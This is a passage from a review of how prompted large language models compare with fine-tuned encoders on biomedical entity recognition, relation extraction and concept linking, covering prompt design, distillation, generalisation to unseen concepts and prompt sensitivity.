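Half of the mentions that the model tended to miss were ambiguous abbreviations, and 18% were general words such as "tumor". "APC" can mean an inherited bowel disease or the gene behind it, and the annotators marked it as a disease. Kim and colleagues, who include one of the corpus's creators, think that annotators would probably label it as a gene today. "DM" can stand for diabetes mellitus, but in this corpus it often means myotonic dystrophy. The model may have missed some of these mentions because it didn't know the term, not because it didn't know the annotation rule, and the counts don't separate the two.

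### Better prompts

If GPT-4 fails because it doesn't know the rules or has no room to reason, changing the prompt should help. Zhao and Goto tested four changes, mostly on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o:

- Similar examples: the prompt includes the three labelled training items most similar to the test item.
- Reasoning first: the model works through the text in ordinary prose and only then converts its conclusions into the required format. The prompt contains no solved examples.
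- Guideline passages: the model receives the parts of the annotation guidelines that apply to the item and checks its answers against them. For BioRED, whose guidelines run to 16 pages, the researchers cut the text into sections by type of entity pair, so that a question about a drug and a disease brings up only the rules for drugs and diseases.
- Prompt optimisation: a language model describes how the predicted labels differ from the correct ones on a batch of 100 items, then rewrites the prompt to reduce the difference. This repeats ten times, and the best three prompts survive each round.

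The table gives F1 for GPT-4o with the first three changes. The last column shows a fine-tuned BERT-type model.

| Dataset | Basic prompt | Similar examples | Similar examples and guidelines | Reasoning first | Reasoning first and guidelines | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR, chemicals | 0.775 | 0.809 | 0.845 | 0.850 | 0.902 | 0.940 |
| BC5CDR, diseases | 0.519 | 0.634 | 0.659 | 0.684 | 0.760 | 0.866 |
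| NCBI-Disease | 0.676 | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.757 | 0.810 | 0.897 |
| BC5CDR, relations | 0.618 | 0.654 | 0.647 | 0.741 | 0.781 | 0.650 |
| BioRED, relations | 0.274 | 0.318 | 0.497 | 0.406 | 0.567 | 0.589 |
| LitCovid | 0.744 | 0.798 | – | 0.873 | – | 0.861 |
| HoC | 0.797 | 0.786 | – | 0.841 | – | 0.873 |

LitCovid and HoC have no detailed guidelines. Prompt optimisation, tested on only two datasets, added 2.4 points on LitCovid and 1.6 on BC5CDR chemicals to the scores achieved with similar examples in the prompt. Many of the rewritten prompts contained remarks that a model cannot use while labelling a single article, such as the distribution of labels in the dataset. Zhao and Goto do not recommend the method because of the computing it requires.

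Having the model reason before answering raised scores on every dataset, by 4 to 17 points, although it gave the model no information about the dataset. This part of the gap therefore cannot come from unfamiliar conventions or missing medical facts. The result fits the scleroderma case, where GPT-4 found the right answer once it could write freely. Han and colleagues found that forcing valid output hardly changed most models' scores, but this doesn't contradict the result, because their test changed whether answers were valid, not whether the models reasoned first.

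Adding the guidelines to reasoning raised scores by another 4 to 8 points on four datasets and by 16 points on BioRED, where a label such as "negative correlation" has a meaning that few readers would guess. Some of this gain may not come from the guidelines, because the guideline step also has the model review its own answers, and the study didn't test a review without guidelines. Written definitions also helped GPT-4 match rare diseases in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

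These gains might have come from the newer model alone, so Zhao and Goto repeated two of the tests on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 that Chen and colleagues had used. On BC5CDR chemicals, GPT-4's score rose from 0.770 with the basic prompt to 0.881 with reasoning and guidelines, almost as high as GPT-4o's. Better prompting alone thus closed about two thirds of the gap with the fine-tuned model. On LitCovid, GPT-4's score rose less, from 0.707 to 0.809. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that reasons before answering, scored below GPT-4o's best result on all seven datasets.

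### Where the prompted model caught up

With its best prompt, GPT-4o outscored the BERT model on LitCovid and BC5CDR relations and trailed it by about two points on BioRED. Both of the results in GPT-4o's favour should be read with caution. Its lead on LitCovid is about one point on a sample of 500 articles, and the best published system in Chen and colleagues' table scored 0.892, compared with GPT-4o's 0.873. The LitCovid website also displays the topic labels, so GPT-4o may have seen some of them in training.

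The lead on BC5CDR relations is much larger, at 13 points. But the researchers found no published BERT result, so they trained the model themselves, and it classified almost every pair as unrelated until they removed many of the negative examples. A better BERT baseline might narrow the gap. The paper also gives GPT-4o's score as 0.871 in one place, which cannot be right because it is higher than both the precision (0.761) and the recall (0.833).

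With its best prompts, GPT-4o closed 61% to 77% of the gap with BERT on the three named entity recognition datasets, but still scored 4 to 11 points lower. Some annotation conventions may be missing from the guidelines, or hard to apply from a written description. People have the same difficulty, and annotation projects usually train new annotators by showing them where their labels differ from the correct ones.

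Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, automated this training. A model labels ten documents, a program finds the most common kind of disagreement with the human labels, and the model writes a new rule to prevent it. In one case the model had skipped conditions in a list, such as "anemia" and "rash" after "patients with", so the new rule required it to mark each item. The researchers report that guidelines improved the annotations of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models on NCBI-Disease, BC5CDR and BioRED, that reasoning models did better than others, and that the revision process helped further. In their pilot tests, smaller models did not reliably follow the revised rules.

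Other researchers have also tried putting information from the labels into the prompt. *Improving large language models for clinical named entity recognition via prompt engineering* describes adding rules about which kinds of phrase to include, because GPT models' answers often differed from the annotations in grammatical structure. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guideline-Augmented Multi-Agent Framework for Schema-as-Code Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*, have a model infer rules from the training labels and check them against annotated data before using them. Plain examples may work better than rules for identifying boundaries. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that adding examples reduced uncertainty about where specialised names end more effectively than rewording the instructions did.

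The evidence on how to supply guidelines is mixed. Zhao and Goto at first put the complete guidelines into the prompt and saw almost no improvement, possibly because of their length. Kim and colleagues did the same in 2025 with the guidelines for NCBI-Disease and gained ten points. These were only a few pages long, and the scoring required the four categories, which the short instruction named but did not explain.

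In *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2026) instead attribute GPT-5's low score on NCBI-Disease (0.691) to domain terminology, and they write that advanced prompting helps little with extraction. However, their own tests used simple prompts, and the older GPT-4o reached 0.810 on the same dataset with reasoning and guidelines. Guidelines contain few medical terms that a model could not learn elsewhere, so terminology is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

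### A small model trained on a large model's labels

Zhao and Goto also replaced the human annotators with GPT-4o. This is a form of distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. For HoC, they collected 3,000 PubMed articles published after April 2024, had GPT-4o label them, and fine-tuned BioLinkBERT on the labelled articles. For BC5CDR relations, they did the same with 2,361 recent articles, in which GPT-4o found 5,930 relations between chemicals and diseases. They tested both small models on the original human-labelled test sets.

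| Dataset | GPT-4o, best prompt | BERT trained on GPT-4o's labels | BERT trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoC | 0.841 | 0.817 | 0.873 |
| BC5CDR, relations | 0.781 | 0.646 | 0.650 |

On BC5CDR, a small model trained on GPT-4o's labels did as well as one trained on human labels. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels could not have learned from pretraining which relations the dataset counts, and it saw no human labels in training, so that information came from GPT-4o and the half page of guidelines in GPT-4o's prompt. For this task, GPT-4o therefore already had nearly all the knowledge that a small model gains from human labels, and a lack of domain knowledge cannot explain a low score with a basic prompt.

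The small model scored about the same with either set of labels and stayed more than 13 points below GPT-4o. The encoder or its training, rather than the quality of GPT-4o's labels, therefore seems to have limited the score. On HoC, by contrast, BioLinkBERT scored 5.6 points higher when trained on 1,108 human-labelled articles than on 3,000 labelled by GPT-4o. HoC has no detailed guidelines that GPT-4o could have followed, so the human labels may have contained conventions that were missing from GPT-4o's prompt.

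Zhao and Goto did not try distillation on named entity recognition, where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators more often. A small model trained on GPT-4o's labels would probably learn to mark entity boundaries the way GPT-4o does, and Ye and Mitchell's results show how much noisy labels reduce BioLinkBERT's performance on that task.

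## Tests on unseen concepts and other corpora

A fine-tuned model that scores well on a dataset's test portion may have learned to recognise diseases in general, or only that dataset's diseases and annotation rules. To find out which, researchers score it separately on the test mentions that the training examples don't cover, or test it on a corpus that another team annotated.

### New names and new concepts

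Kim and Kang (2021), in *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, divided the test mentions of NCBI-Disease and BC5CDR into three groups. If $E$ is the set of mentions in the training portion and $C$ the set of concepts they refer to, a test mention $e$ of concept $c$ is:

- seen, if $e \in E$
- a new name, if $e \notin E$ but $c \in C$, as when the test has "Motrin" and the training text only "ibuprofen"
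- a new concept, if $e \notin E$ and $c \notin C$

They fine-tuned several encoders and measured recall on each group. Precision cannot be split this way, because a false positive belongs to none of the groups. For comparison, they built a dictionary that marks every phrase the annotators had marked in the training portion. The table gives recall in percent.

| Dataset | Group | Share of test mentions | Dictionary | BERT | BioBERT | PubMedBERT |
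|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | Seen | 62% | 88.8 | 95.0 | 95.5 | 94.5 |
| | New name | 20% | 0 | 79.0 | 80.9 | 81.1 |
| | New concept | 17% | 0 | 70.7 | 84.1 | 77.7 |
| BC5CDR, diseases | Seen | 63% | 96.7 | 91.5 | 93.3 | 93.1 |
| | New name | 21% | 0 | 64.0 | 74.9 | 78.3 |
| | New concept | 16% | 0 | 63.4 | 73.7 | 75.7 |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | Seen | 61% | 96.2 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 98.3 |
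| | New name | 9% | 0 | 72.4 | 82.1 | 85.5 |
| | New concept | 29% | 0 | 81.1 | 87.0 | 88.2 |

The paper lists these shares under "validation", but the totals match the test portions, so the two columns seem to have changed places.

More than 60% of the test mentions also occur in the training data, and a plain dictionary finds roughly 90% or more of those. Overall recall therefore overstates how well the encoders handle unfamiliar names. Their recall is 10 to 28 points lower on new concepts than on seen mentions, and plain BERT has the largest drop on every dataset.

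Fine-tuned small models do fairly well on diseases that the training text never mentions. BioBERT found 84% of the new concepts in NCBI-Disease, and PubMedBERT found 78%. In Ye and Mitchell's tests, Mistral prompted with ten examples found 77% of all the mentions in that dataset, including the easy ones. So the small models' lead on this dataset does not come only from memorised names. They could have learned what a disease name looks like, or which phrases these annotators mark, and either would help with new concepts in the same corpus.

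Biomedical pretraining helps mostly with mentions outside the training portion, which account for at least 80% of the best encoder's lead in recall over plain BERT on each dataset. BERT is within two points of the biomedical encoders on seen mentions, but up to 14 points behind on new names and 13 on new concepts. Abbreviations account for much of the lead. In NCBI-Disease, BioBERT found 90% of the abbreviated new concepts, and BERT found 65%.

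Kim and Kang also tested the same encoders on a new disease, using 5,000 sentences containing "COVID-19". BioBERT recognised the name 45.7% of the time after training on NCBI-Disease and 3.4% after training on BC5CDR. When they shortened the name to "COVID" in the same sentences, the figures rose to 85.8% and 55.1%, so the unusual combination of letters and a number was the main obstacle. NCBI-Disease includes one disease with a similar name, "EA-2". When they changed it to "EA" in the training text, recall on COVID-19 fell from 45.7% to 11.2%, so that single entry accounted for most of the model's success after training on NCBI-Disease.

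A sample of 100 errors on unfamiliar BC5CDR diseases points to the same weakness. In 36 of them, BioBERT had relied on how the annotators labelled individual words in the training data. For example, "encephalopathy" always began a mention in the training data, so the model left "acute" out of "acute encephalopathy".

### Another team's corpus

A new concept in the same corpus still follows the same annotation rules. Another corpus usually has different vocabulary and different rules, and performance drops much more. *HunFlair2 in a cross-corpus evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition* (Sänger, Garda and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study by Giorgi and Bader, in which neural networks lost an average of 31 F1 points on a corpus they had not trained on.

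Kim and Kang's results give a rough estimate of how much of such a loss comes from new vocabulary. If every mention in the NCBI-Disease test were a new concept, BioBERT's recall would fall by about 6 points, from 90.5% to 84.1%. The same calculation gives a drop of 13 points for BC5CDR diseases and 6 for chemicals. New vocabulary would then explain less than half of a 31-point drop, and differences in annotation rules and kinds of text would have to explain the rest. This is only a guide, because it compares a drop in recall with a drop in F1 and the two studies used different models.

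Sänger and colleagues tested five tools that both find and link entities, on three corpora that none of the tools had trained on. Their own tool, HunFlair2, did best with an average F1 of 58.8%, and PubTator, the US National Library of Medicine's annotation service, reached 54.3%. The other three averaged between 24% and 38%. Developers had reported 73% to 97% for two of these tools on familiar corpora, but those figures cover linking alone, so the real loss is smaller than the gap between the scores. PubTator did better on the new gene corpus (85.9%) than on its own (72.7%). About 96% of the genes in the new corpus are human, compared with 48% in PubTator's, so PubTator had to identify the species less often.

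Some losses came purely from differences in annotation conventions. The annotators of one corpus linked "mouse" to the entry for the house mouse, while the tool BERN2 linked it to an entry for unspecified mice and the tool bent linked it to the mouse genus. This mismatch was the main reason for their low species scores, which were 14% for BERN2 and 10% for bent, compared with 50% for HunFlair2. Corpora also differ in how they annotate "breast and ovarian cancer". They may mark it as one mention with two codes, as the separate mentions "breast" and "ovarian cancer", or as the full names "breast cancer" and "ovarian cancer", where the first name skips the words in between.

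The two most used disease corpora, NCBI-Disease and BC5CDR, also differ in subject. Leaman, Islamaj and Lu (2026) found in *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* that congenital and hereditary diseases are the largest group in NCBI-Disease, with 23% of annotations. The largest groups in BC5CDR are general pathological conditions (20%) and cardiovascular diseases (17%). Disorders caused by chemicals make up 5.8% of disease annotations in BC5CDR and 0.05% in NCBI-Disease. The NCBI-Disease abstracts are also old, with 91% dating from before 2000. A model tuned on one corpus and tested on the other therefore has to handle new diseases and new annotation rules at once, and its score can't show how much each affected its performance.

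Tuning on other corpora still helps. In *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models*, a 9-billion-parameter model tuned on several Chinese and English datasets scored 69.2% on NCBI-Disease, which was not among them. An untuned model of the same size scored 39.2%, and the far larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 63.0%. Models tuned on NCBI-Disease itself reach 87% to 91%, so training on its own labels adds about 20 points. Without those labels, the small model beat DeepSeek-R1 by only 6 points and scored below the 81% that GPT-4o reached in Zhao and Goto's tests with reasoning and the annotation guidelines.

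The loss varies with the corpus. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (2025) reports that a tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 83.1% on an unseen gene corpus, ahead of PubMedBERT, but 73.7% on an unseen chemical corpus.

### Small models without labels for the task

An ordinary encoder cannot label entity types that were absent from its training, because its output layer covers only the types it was trained on. *GLiNER-BioMed* (Yazdani, Stepanov and Teodoro, 2026) avoids this limit by taking the type names as input along with the text. A single encoder produces vectors for both, and the model scores every stretch of up to 12 words against every type name. The largest version of this design has 478 million parameters.

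Large models supplied most of the encoder's training labels. The 70-billion-parameter OpenBioLLM labelled 10,000 passages, and an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on those labels labelled another 105,000. The encoder trained on all these passages, then on 19,000 general texts, most of them also labelled by machine. Without using the labels of eight biomedical datasets, it scored 59.8% on them pooled, under lenient scoring, where any overlap with the annotated mention counts as correct. The table compares this score with exact-match F1 after fine-tuning on each dataset.

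| Dataset | No labels, overlap F1 | Fine-tuned, exact F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | 77.1 | 87.8 |
| NCBI-Disease | 64.7 | 85.6 |
| BioRED | 74.9 | 89.7 |
| N2C2 (medication in health records) | 60.5 | 90.0 |
| TAC (drug labels) | 64.4 | 89.2 |
| CADEC (patients' posts) | 34.4 | 77.7 |
| CHIA (clinical trial criteria) | 46.6 | 64.7 |
| Biomed NER | 47.2 | 52.6 |

Labels add an average of 21 points, even though the second column uses the stricter rule. The fine-tuned TAC and CADEC scores leave out interrupted mentions, which makes those two corpora somewhat easier.

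GLiNER-BioMed also beat the large models in the study. OpenBioLLM, its own teacher, scored 36.3%, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 37.7%. These are weak baselines, because the researchers ran OpenBioLLM in a compressed form and switched off Qwen3's reasoning. On NCBI-Disease, GPT-4o scored 74% to 80% in Kim and colleagues' tests when any overlap counted as a match. GLiNER-BioMed scored 65% there, and a second version that encodes text and type names separately scored 77%. Without labels for the task, then, the small model performs roughly as well as GPT-4o, with no clear lead. Large models did about as well on the newly labelled prion corpus, even under exact matching.

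Yazdani and colleagues also gave OpenBioLLM the annotated mentions and asked it only for their types. Its score rose from 36.3% to 78.6%, and they conclude that large models can classify mentions but are poor at locating them. Part of the rise is automatic, since NCBI-Disease has only one type. Locating a mention also includes deciding whether the annotators would have marked it, and with lenient scoring that decision matters more than the exact boundaries. Being given the mentions barely helped on CADEC, where OpenBioLLM reached 32.6%. In 86% of its errors there, it labelled a drug's side effect as a symptom, which is usually true but not the label the dataset requires.

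### Linking names outside the training data

Concept linking has the same problem with repeated mentions. Tutubalina, Kadurin and Miftahutdinov (2020), in *Fair Evaluation in Concept Normalization*, found that about 80% of the test mentions in common datasets duplicate another test mention or one in the training or development data. Removing the duplicates left 204 of the 960 test mentions in NCBI-Disease. BioSyn, the small linker that Garda and Leser later combined with GPT-4o, dropped from an average accuracy of 91.8% to 76.7% across six datasets.

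BioSyn's developers had reported in *Biomedical Entity Representations with Synonym Marginalization* (2020) that the model had almost reached the upper bound on NCBI-Disease, because its remaining errors came mostly from ambiguous annotations and abbreviations. BioSyn was wrong more than a quarter of the time on the filtered test, and again in 2026 on Garda and Leser's similarly filtered test.

An untuned BioBERT that picks the nearest name fell even further, from 77.7% to 54.9%, so memorisation during tuning does not explain the whole drop. The researchers had added the training mentions to the vocabulary that the systems search, so even an untuned model can look up a repeated mention. Tuning added 14 points on the full tests and 22 on the filtered ones, so BioSyn had learned something it could apply to new names.

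Tutubalina and colleagues then tested BioSyn on datasets other than the one it was tuned on. The table gives percent accuracy on the filtered tests.

| Test set | Untuned BioBERT | BioSyn, tuned on the same dataset | BioSyn, tuned on genes | BioSyn, tuned on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | 47.5 | 72.5 | 67.2 | 48.5 |
| BC5CDR, diseases | 65.1 | 74.1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | 79.3 | 83.8 | 82.6 | 73.9 |
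| Side effects, drug labels | 54.7 | 83.2 | 69.9 | 51.5 |
| Side effects, tweets | 14.3 | 60.5 | 21.9 | – |

When tuned only on gene names, the BioSyn linker scored 67.2% on diseases, achieving about four fifths of the improvement that disease labels brought. With just 204 test mentions, each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the remaining difference may be chance. Gene labels contain almost nothing about diseases or how the NCBI-Disease annotators worked, so tuning must have taught BioSyn mainly how to compare a mention with the names in a vocabulary. On tweets, however, only labelled tweets helped much, because patients' wording is so far from the vocabulary's.

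Leaman and colleagues measured overlap again in 2026, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared concepts by the number of distinct concepts in either portion. They report 19.6% for NCBI-Disease and conclude that the dataset demands real generalisation to new concepts. The index makes the overlap look small, because the training portion contains many more concepts than the test. By Tutubalina and colleagues' counts, the two portions have 668 and 203 concepts, with 136 in common:

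$$J = \frac{136}{668+203-136} \approx 18.5\%, \qquad \frac{136}{203} \approx 67\%$$

Two thirds of the test concepts thus occur in training. Even if all of them did, the index would be only 30%.

Some linkers fail completely on new concepts. In *Disease Entity Recognition and Normalization is Improved* (2024), one baseline linked 76% of the mentions in a clinical dataset, but none of the mentions whose concepts were missing from its training data. The right answer was not among its top 50 candidates, so it probably could not output untrained concepts. Linkers that search a vocabulary, such as SapBERT, don't have this limitation. Adding mentions written by a large model to the training data raised accuracy on the missing concepts.

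### Pipelines without task labels

If the transferable skill is matching names, a system should be able to link well without any labels for the task. *Training-Free BioNEL-RAG* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a system. SapBERT retrieves candidates from the vocabulary, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reads the sentence and chooses among them. Neither model trains on the datasets. The table compares the system's accuracy with that of the best rival, a SapBERT-based BioSyn that was tuned on each of the first three datasets but not on the last two.

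| Dataset | Rival | BioNEL-RAG | Difference | Test mentions | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | 92.5 | 93.2 | 0.7 | 960 | 2.3 |
| BC5CDR, diseases | 93.6 | 93.7 | 0.1 | 4,424 | 1.0 |
| BC5CDR, chemicals | 96.6 | 96.9 | 0.3 | 5,385 | 0.7 |
| Genes | 90.5 | 91.4 | 0.9 | 2,987 | 1.5 |
| Side effects, tweets | 60.6 | 61.7 | 1.1 | 2,500 | 2.7 |

The paper gives neither test sizes nor significance tests. The sizes here come from Tutubalina and colleagues, and the margin is the usual 95% one for a difference between two accuracies that average $p$ on $n$ mentions each:

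$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Every difference is within its margin of error. On NCBI-Disease, the lead amounts to about seven mentions. Both systems answered the same questions, so a paired test could detect smaller differences, but it would require knowing how many mentions only one system got right. The repeated mentions make small differences harder to detect, because the tests are less informative than their sizes suggest. The results support the claim that BioNEL-RAG matches tuned linkers on scientific text, but not that it beats them.

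The comparison on tweets omits the strongest competing model, BioSyn tuned on the tweet dataset's own labels. That model scored 83.8% in Tutubalina and colleagues' unfiltered test, 22 points above BioNEL-RAG. The two papers probably used the same test, since the untuned BioBERT baseline scored 33.9% in both.

Most of BioNEL-RAG's accuracy also comes from a small model, SapBERT, which scored 92.0% on NCBI-Disease on its own. Adding Qwen3 raised this to 93.1%. Keeping Qwen3 but replacing SapBERT with a general-purpose encoder lowered accuracy to 81.9%. The system is "training-free" only in that SapBERT had already learned millions of synonyms from UMLS.

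A much larger gain comes from giving the small model more synonyms. In *BioELX* (2026), Wang, Dima and colleagues continued training a multilingual SapBERT on 3.8 million names in 597 languages from the public database Wikidata. They first removed every name that exactly matched a test mention. On sentences in ten languages, with 1,000 mentions each, average accuracy rose from 32.3% to 47.8%. It reached 53.8% when an untuned 8-billion-parameter model re-ranked the candidates. In Thai, the same two steps raised accuracy from 14.0% to 41.2% and then to 48.6%. These differences are far too large to be sampling error. The test covers new names better than new concepts, because a concept could still appear in training under its other names. The filter also did not apply to the UMLS names that SapBERT had learned earlier.

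The small linkers therefore still match names well on new data, although a large model gains the same benefit when it works from SapBERT's candidates. In named entity recognition, the small models keep much of their advantage on new diseases in the same corpus, but lose most of it when the annotation rules change and they have no labels that follow the new rules.

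## What the comparisons mean for evaluating general models

A general model's score on NCBI-Disease depends on the prompt, the annotators' rules and the scoring program, as well as on how well the model understands biomedical text. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model understands the text poorly.

### What a low zero-shot score shows

A zero-shot score measures how well a model does a task under one instruction. Its capability is the best it could do with any reasonable prompt or set-up. If $S(m,e)$ is the score of model $m$ with set-up $e$, and $E$ contains the set-ups that researchers have tried, then

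$$C(m) \;\ge\; \max_{e \in E} S(m,e)$$

A low score therefore measures how well a model does with a particular prompt, and is only a lower limit on what the model can do. GPT-4o scored 0.676 on NCBI-Disease with a basic prompt, but 0.810 when Zhao and Goto let it reason first and gave it the annotation guidelines.

Even a score of zero may be a poor measure of a model's ability. In *PubMedCausal* (2026), a test of extracting causes and effects from biomedical text, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored zero with all six prompting strategies because the scoring program could not read its answers. Fine-tuning does not always solve such problems. On the task of detecting causal statements, the fine-tuned version of the same model found none, and the researchers suspect that it had overfitted to a narrow output pattern.

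A low zero-shot score is a good reason not to use that model with that prompt for the task. It does not show that the model lacks medical knowledge, that a better prompt would fail, or that a small model with a higher score understands the text better.

Trying many prompts can also lead researchers to overestimate a model's performance. If they compare fifty prompts on the test set, the best one will lead partly by luck, so they should choose the prompt on separate development data.

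### A design that would separate the causes

To find out why a small fine-tuned model beats a large prompted one, researchers would need to vary one thing at a time on the same test set. They could test prompted and fine-tuned versions of a small and a large generative model from the same family, each with and without the annotation guidelines, and with and without a dictionary. That makes $2^4 = 16$ combinations. An encoder can't be included in the prompted combinations because it can't follow instructions, but a fine-tuned one could serve as an extra comparison.

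| Two cells that differ only in | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Everything the model gains from the labels, including conventions and output format |
| Model size | The effect of size, including any extra knowledge that a larger model has |
| Guidelines | The effect of conventions that people have written down |
| Dictionary | The effect of access to names and codes |

Labels and guidelines teach some of the same rules, so their effects overlap. Suppose a prompted large model scores 0.70 without guidelines and 0.80 with them, while the tuned version scores 0.88 either way. Tuning then adds 0.18 without guidelines but only 0.08 with them:

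$$(0.88-0.70)-(0.88-0.80)=0.10$$

Written rules can thus replace 0.10 of the 0.18 that tuning added. The other 0.08 might come from unwritten rules or unfamiliar terms. Also testing versions of each model with extra medical pretraining, as Han and colleagues did for Japanese case reports, would help separate these two possible causes.

Published studies cover only parts of this grid, most thoroughly the comparisons of size and tuning without guidelines or a dictionary. *PVminerLLM* (2026) tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, both prompted and tuned, on text written by patients. On this task, labels mattered more than size. Fine-tuning raised scores substantially, and although the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did best, with an F1 of 0.87 for finding the relevant passages, the small and medium-sized models came close to it after tuning.

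*Do LLMs Surpass Encoders for Biomedical NER?* (Obeidat, Al Nahian and Kavuluru, 2025) compared tuned encoders of 0.3 to 0.4 billion parameters with tuned generative models of 7 and 8 billion. All these models count as small here, but the generative ones are about twenty times larger. The generative models had to label every word, as an encoder does, which removed one common difference between the two types. Under exact matching, the better generative model beat the best encoder on four of five datasets, by 1.9 to 7.9 points, and trailed by half a point on the fifth. The largest lead comes from a test with only 80 mentions.

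On BC5CDR, Obeidat and colleagues' tuned Mistral led the best encoder by 1.9 points, while Ye and Mitchell's larger tuned Mistral trailed the best encoder in their study by 7. The two teams used different versions of Mistral and different training settings, so reliably estimating the effect of size requires comparing results within one study.

The way researchers tune an encoder matters too. In *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (2025), tuned 8-billion-parameter models averaged 0.89 to 0.90 on clinical relation extraction. The large version of GatorTron, a clinical encoder, averaged 0.84 with an ordinary output layer and 0.87 when the researchers posed the task as a question. The form of the task therefore accounted for about half of the gap between GatorTron and the larger models.

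There is less evidence on models given guidelines. Zhao and Goto gave guidelines to prompted large models but tuned none of them, so their results can't show whether models learn the same rules from guidelines as from labelled examples. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) provides indirect evidence from outside biomedicine. Listing the permitted labels in the prompt lowered the F1 of small models already tuned for relation extraction, and the share of valid answers hardly changed (88.2% with the list, 87.5% without). The models had probably learned the labels in training, but guidelines contain far more information than a list of labels, so the result may not apply to them.

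In their concept-linking comparison, Garda and Leser give every model the same candidates but do not vary the guidelines. Combining guidelines with a dictionary would be especially useful on MedMentions, where annotation conventions may affect many links.

### Prompts written for older models

Hou and colleagues reused the 2023 prompts of Chen and colleagues, so their results show the effect of replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 and changing nothing else. But this can underestimate the newer model, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

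One result suggests that an unclear prompt can lower a general model's score. On a dataset of plain-language summaries of Cochrane medical reviews, GPT-5 scored 0.107 without examples, less than half of GPT-4's 0.238. Five examples raised GPT-5 to 0.212 but GPT-4 only to 0.247. GPT-5 is unlikely to be half as good as GPT-4 at rewriting medical text for lay readers. The instruction probably didn't specify the expected length or style, which the examples then made clear. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore structured prompts, tools or retrieval.

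Experiments outside biomedicine confirm that prompts transfer unevenly. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimised a prompt for each of 11 models and tried it on the others, testing whether they could judge if one statement follows from another. Borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4% compared with the receiving model's original prompt. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers between models helped, 16 hurt and two made no difference. A weaker model's prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.5% to 17.6%.

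*Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that the best prompt templates can differ even between models of the same family. A prompt written for an older model may therefore help or hurt a newer one from the same developer, and finding out which requires testing the newer model with new prompts too.

### Changes of wording

Two teams tested GPT-4 on NCBI-Disease with five examples. Chen and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.639, while *Retrieval augmented generation based dynamic prompting for few-shot biomedical named entity recognition* (2025) reported 0.469. This 17-point difference may come from the prompt, the examples, the model version or the scoring. It is more than half the 27-point gap between Chen and colleagues' GPT-4 score and that of the best fine-tuned system.

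The teams also disagree about whether similar examples help. Chen and colleagues, who chose examples by comparing vectors, saw no benefit for named entity recognition. In the other study, similar examples raised GPT-4's score on NCBI-Disease from 0.469 to 0.601. The second team's best method on that dataset chose examples that shared distinctive words with the test text, but it made no difference on MedMentions.

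Murin (2026) isolated the effect of prompt wording in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*. He wrote three prompts for extracting the same information from hospital discharge summaries. One was in continuous prose, one required quotations as evidence, and one was a questionnaire. He ran them on GPT-5.4 and the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano. One task was to choose the main reason for admission from 47 options.

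| What changed | Notes with a different main reason |
|---|---|
| Wording, GPT-5.4 | 11–12% |
| Wording, GPT-5.4 nano | 26–32% |
| Model, same prompt | 46–48% |

The study measures agreement, not accuracy, so it cannot show which answers were right. It does show that the larger model was less sensitive to wording, and that changing the model mattered much more than rephrasing the prompt.

For each note, Murin also asked the models about 17 facts, such as whether the patient had acute kidney injury. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "not documented". In 69% of the disagreements between prompts, one answer was "no" and the other "not documented". Only 2% were between "yes" and "no". Much of the sensitivity to wording therefore came from the fine distinction the labels drew between a condition the note ruled out and one it did not mention.

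*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) found that defining the prompt carefully often improved results on medical reports more than trying several large models did. This need not conflict with Murin's result, because his prompts expressed the same scheme in different words, while a better definition can give a model new information about what to extract.

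Some models are much more sensitive to prompt changes than others. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026) used two prompts that differed only in the structure of the answer template. GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, gave stable results on heart-scan reports, while a Mistral model was very sensitive to the change. In *BioPulse-QA* (2026), rewording questions about clinical guidelines raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 from 0.65 to 0.80 but changed GPT-4o's by only 0.02.

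The scoring method can exaggerate how much a model's results depend on the prompt. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompts on general benchmarks. On a set of school science questions, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored from 0.25 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, when scoring was based on the probabilities it gave to the answer options. When another language model judged its written answers instead, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 0.28 to 0.005. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

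A lenient judge is less suitable for named entity recognition, where an entity's boundaries are part of the answer. Reporting both exact and overlapping matches would at least show how much of a change in score comes from boundaries.

### Public test sets

Many of these datasets have been on the web for years with their labels, so large models may have been trained on them. Exposure to the labels could give a large model a big advantage. The abstracts alone give it little, because PubMedBERT was probably pretrained on most of them too.

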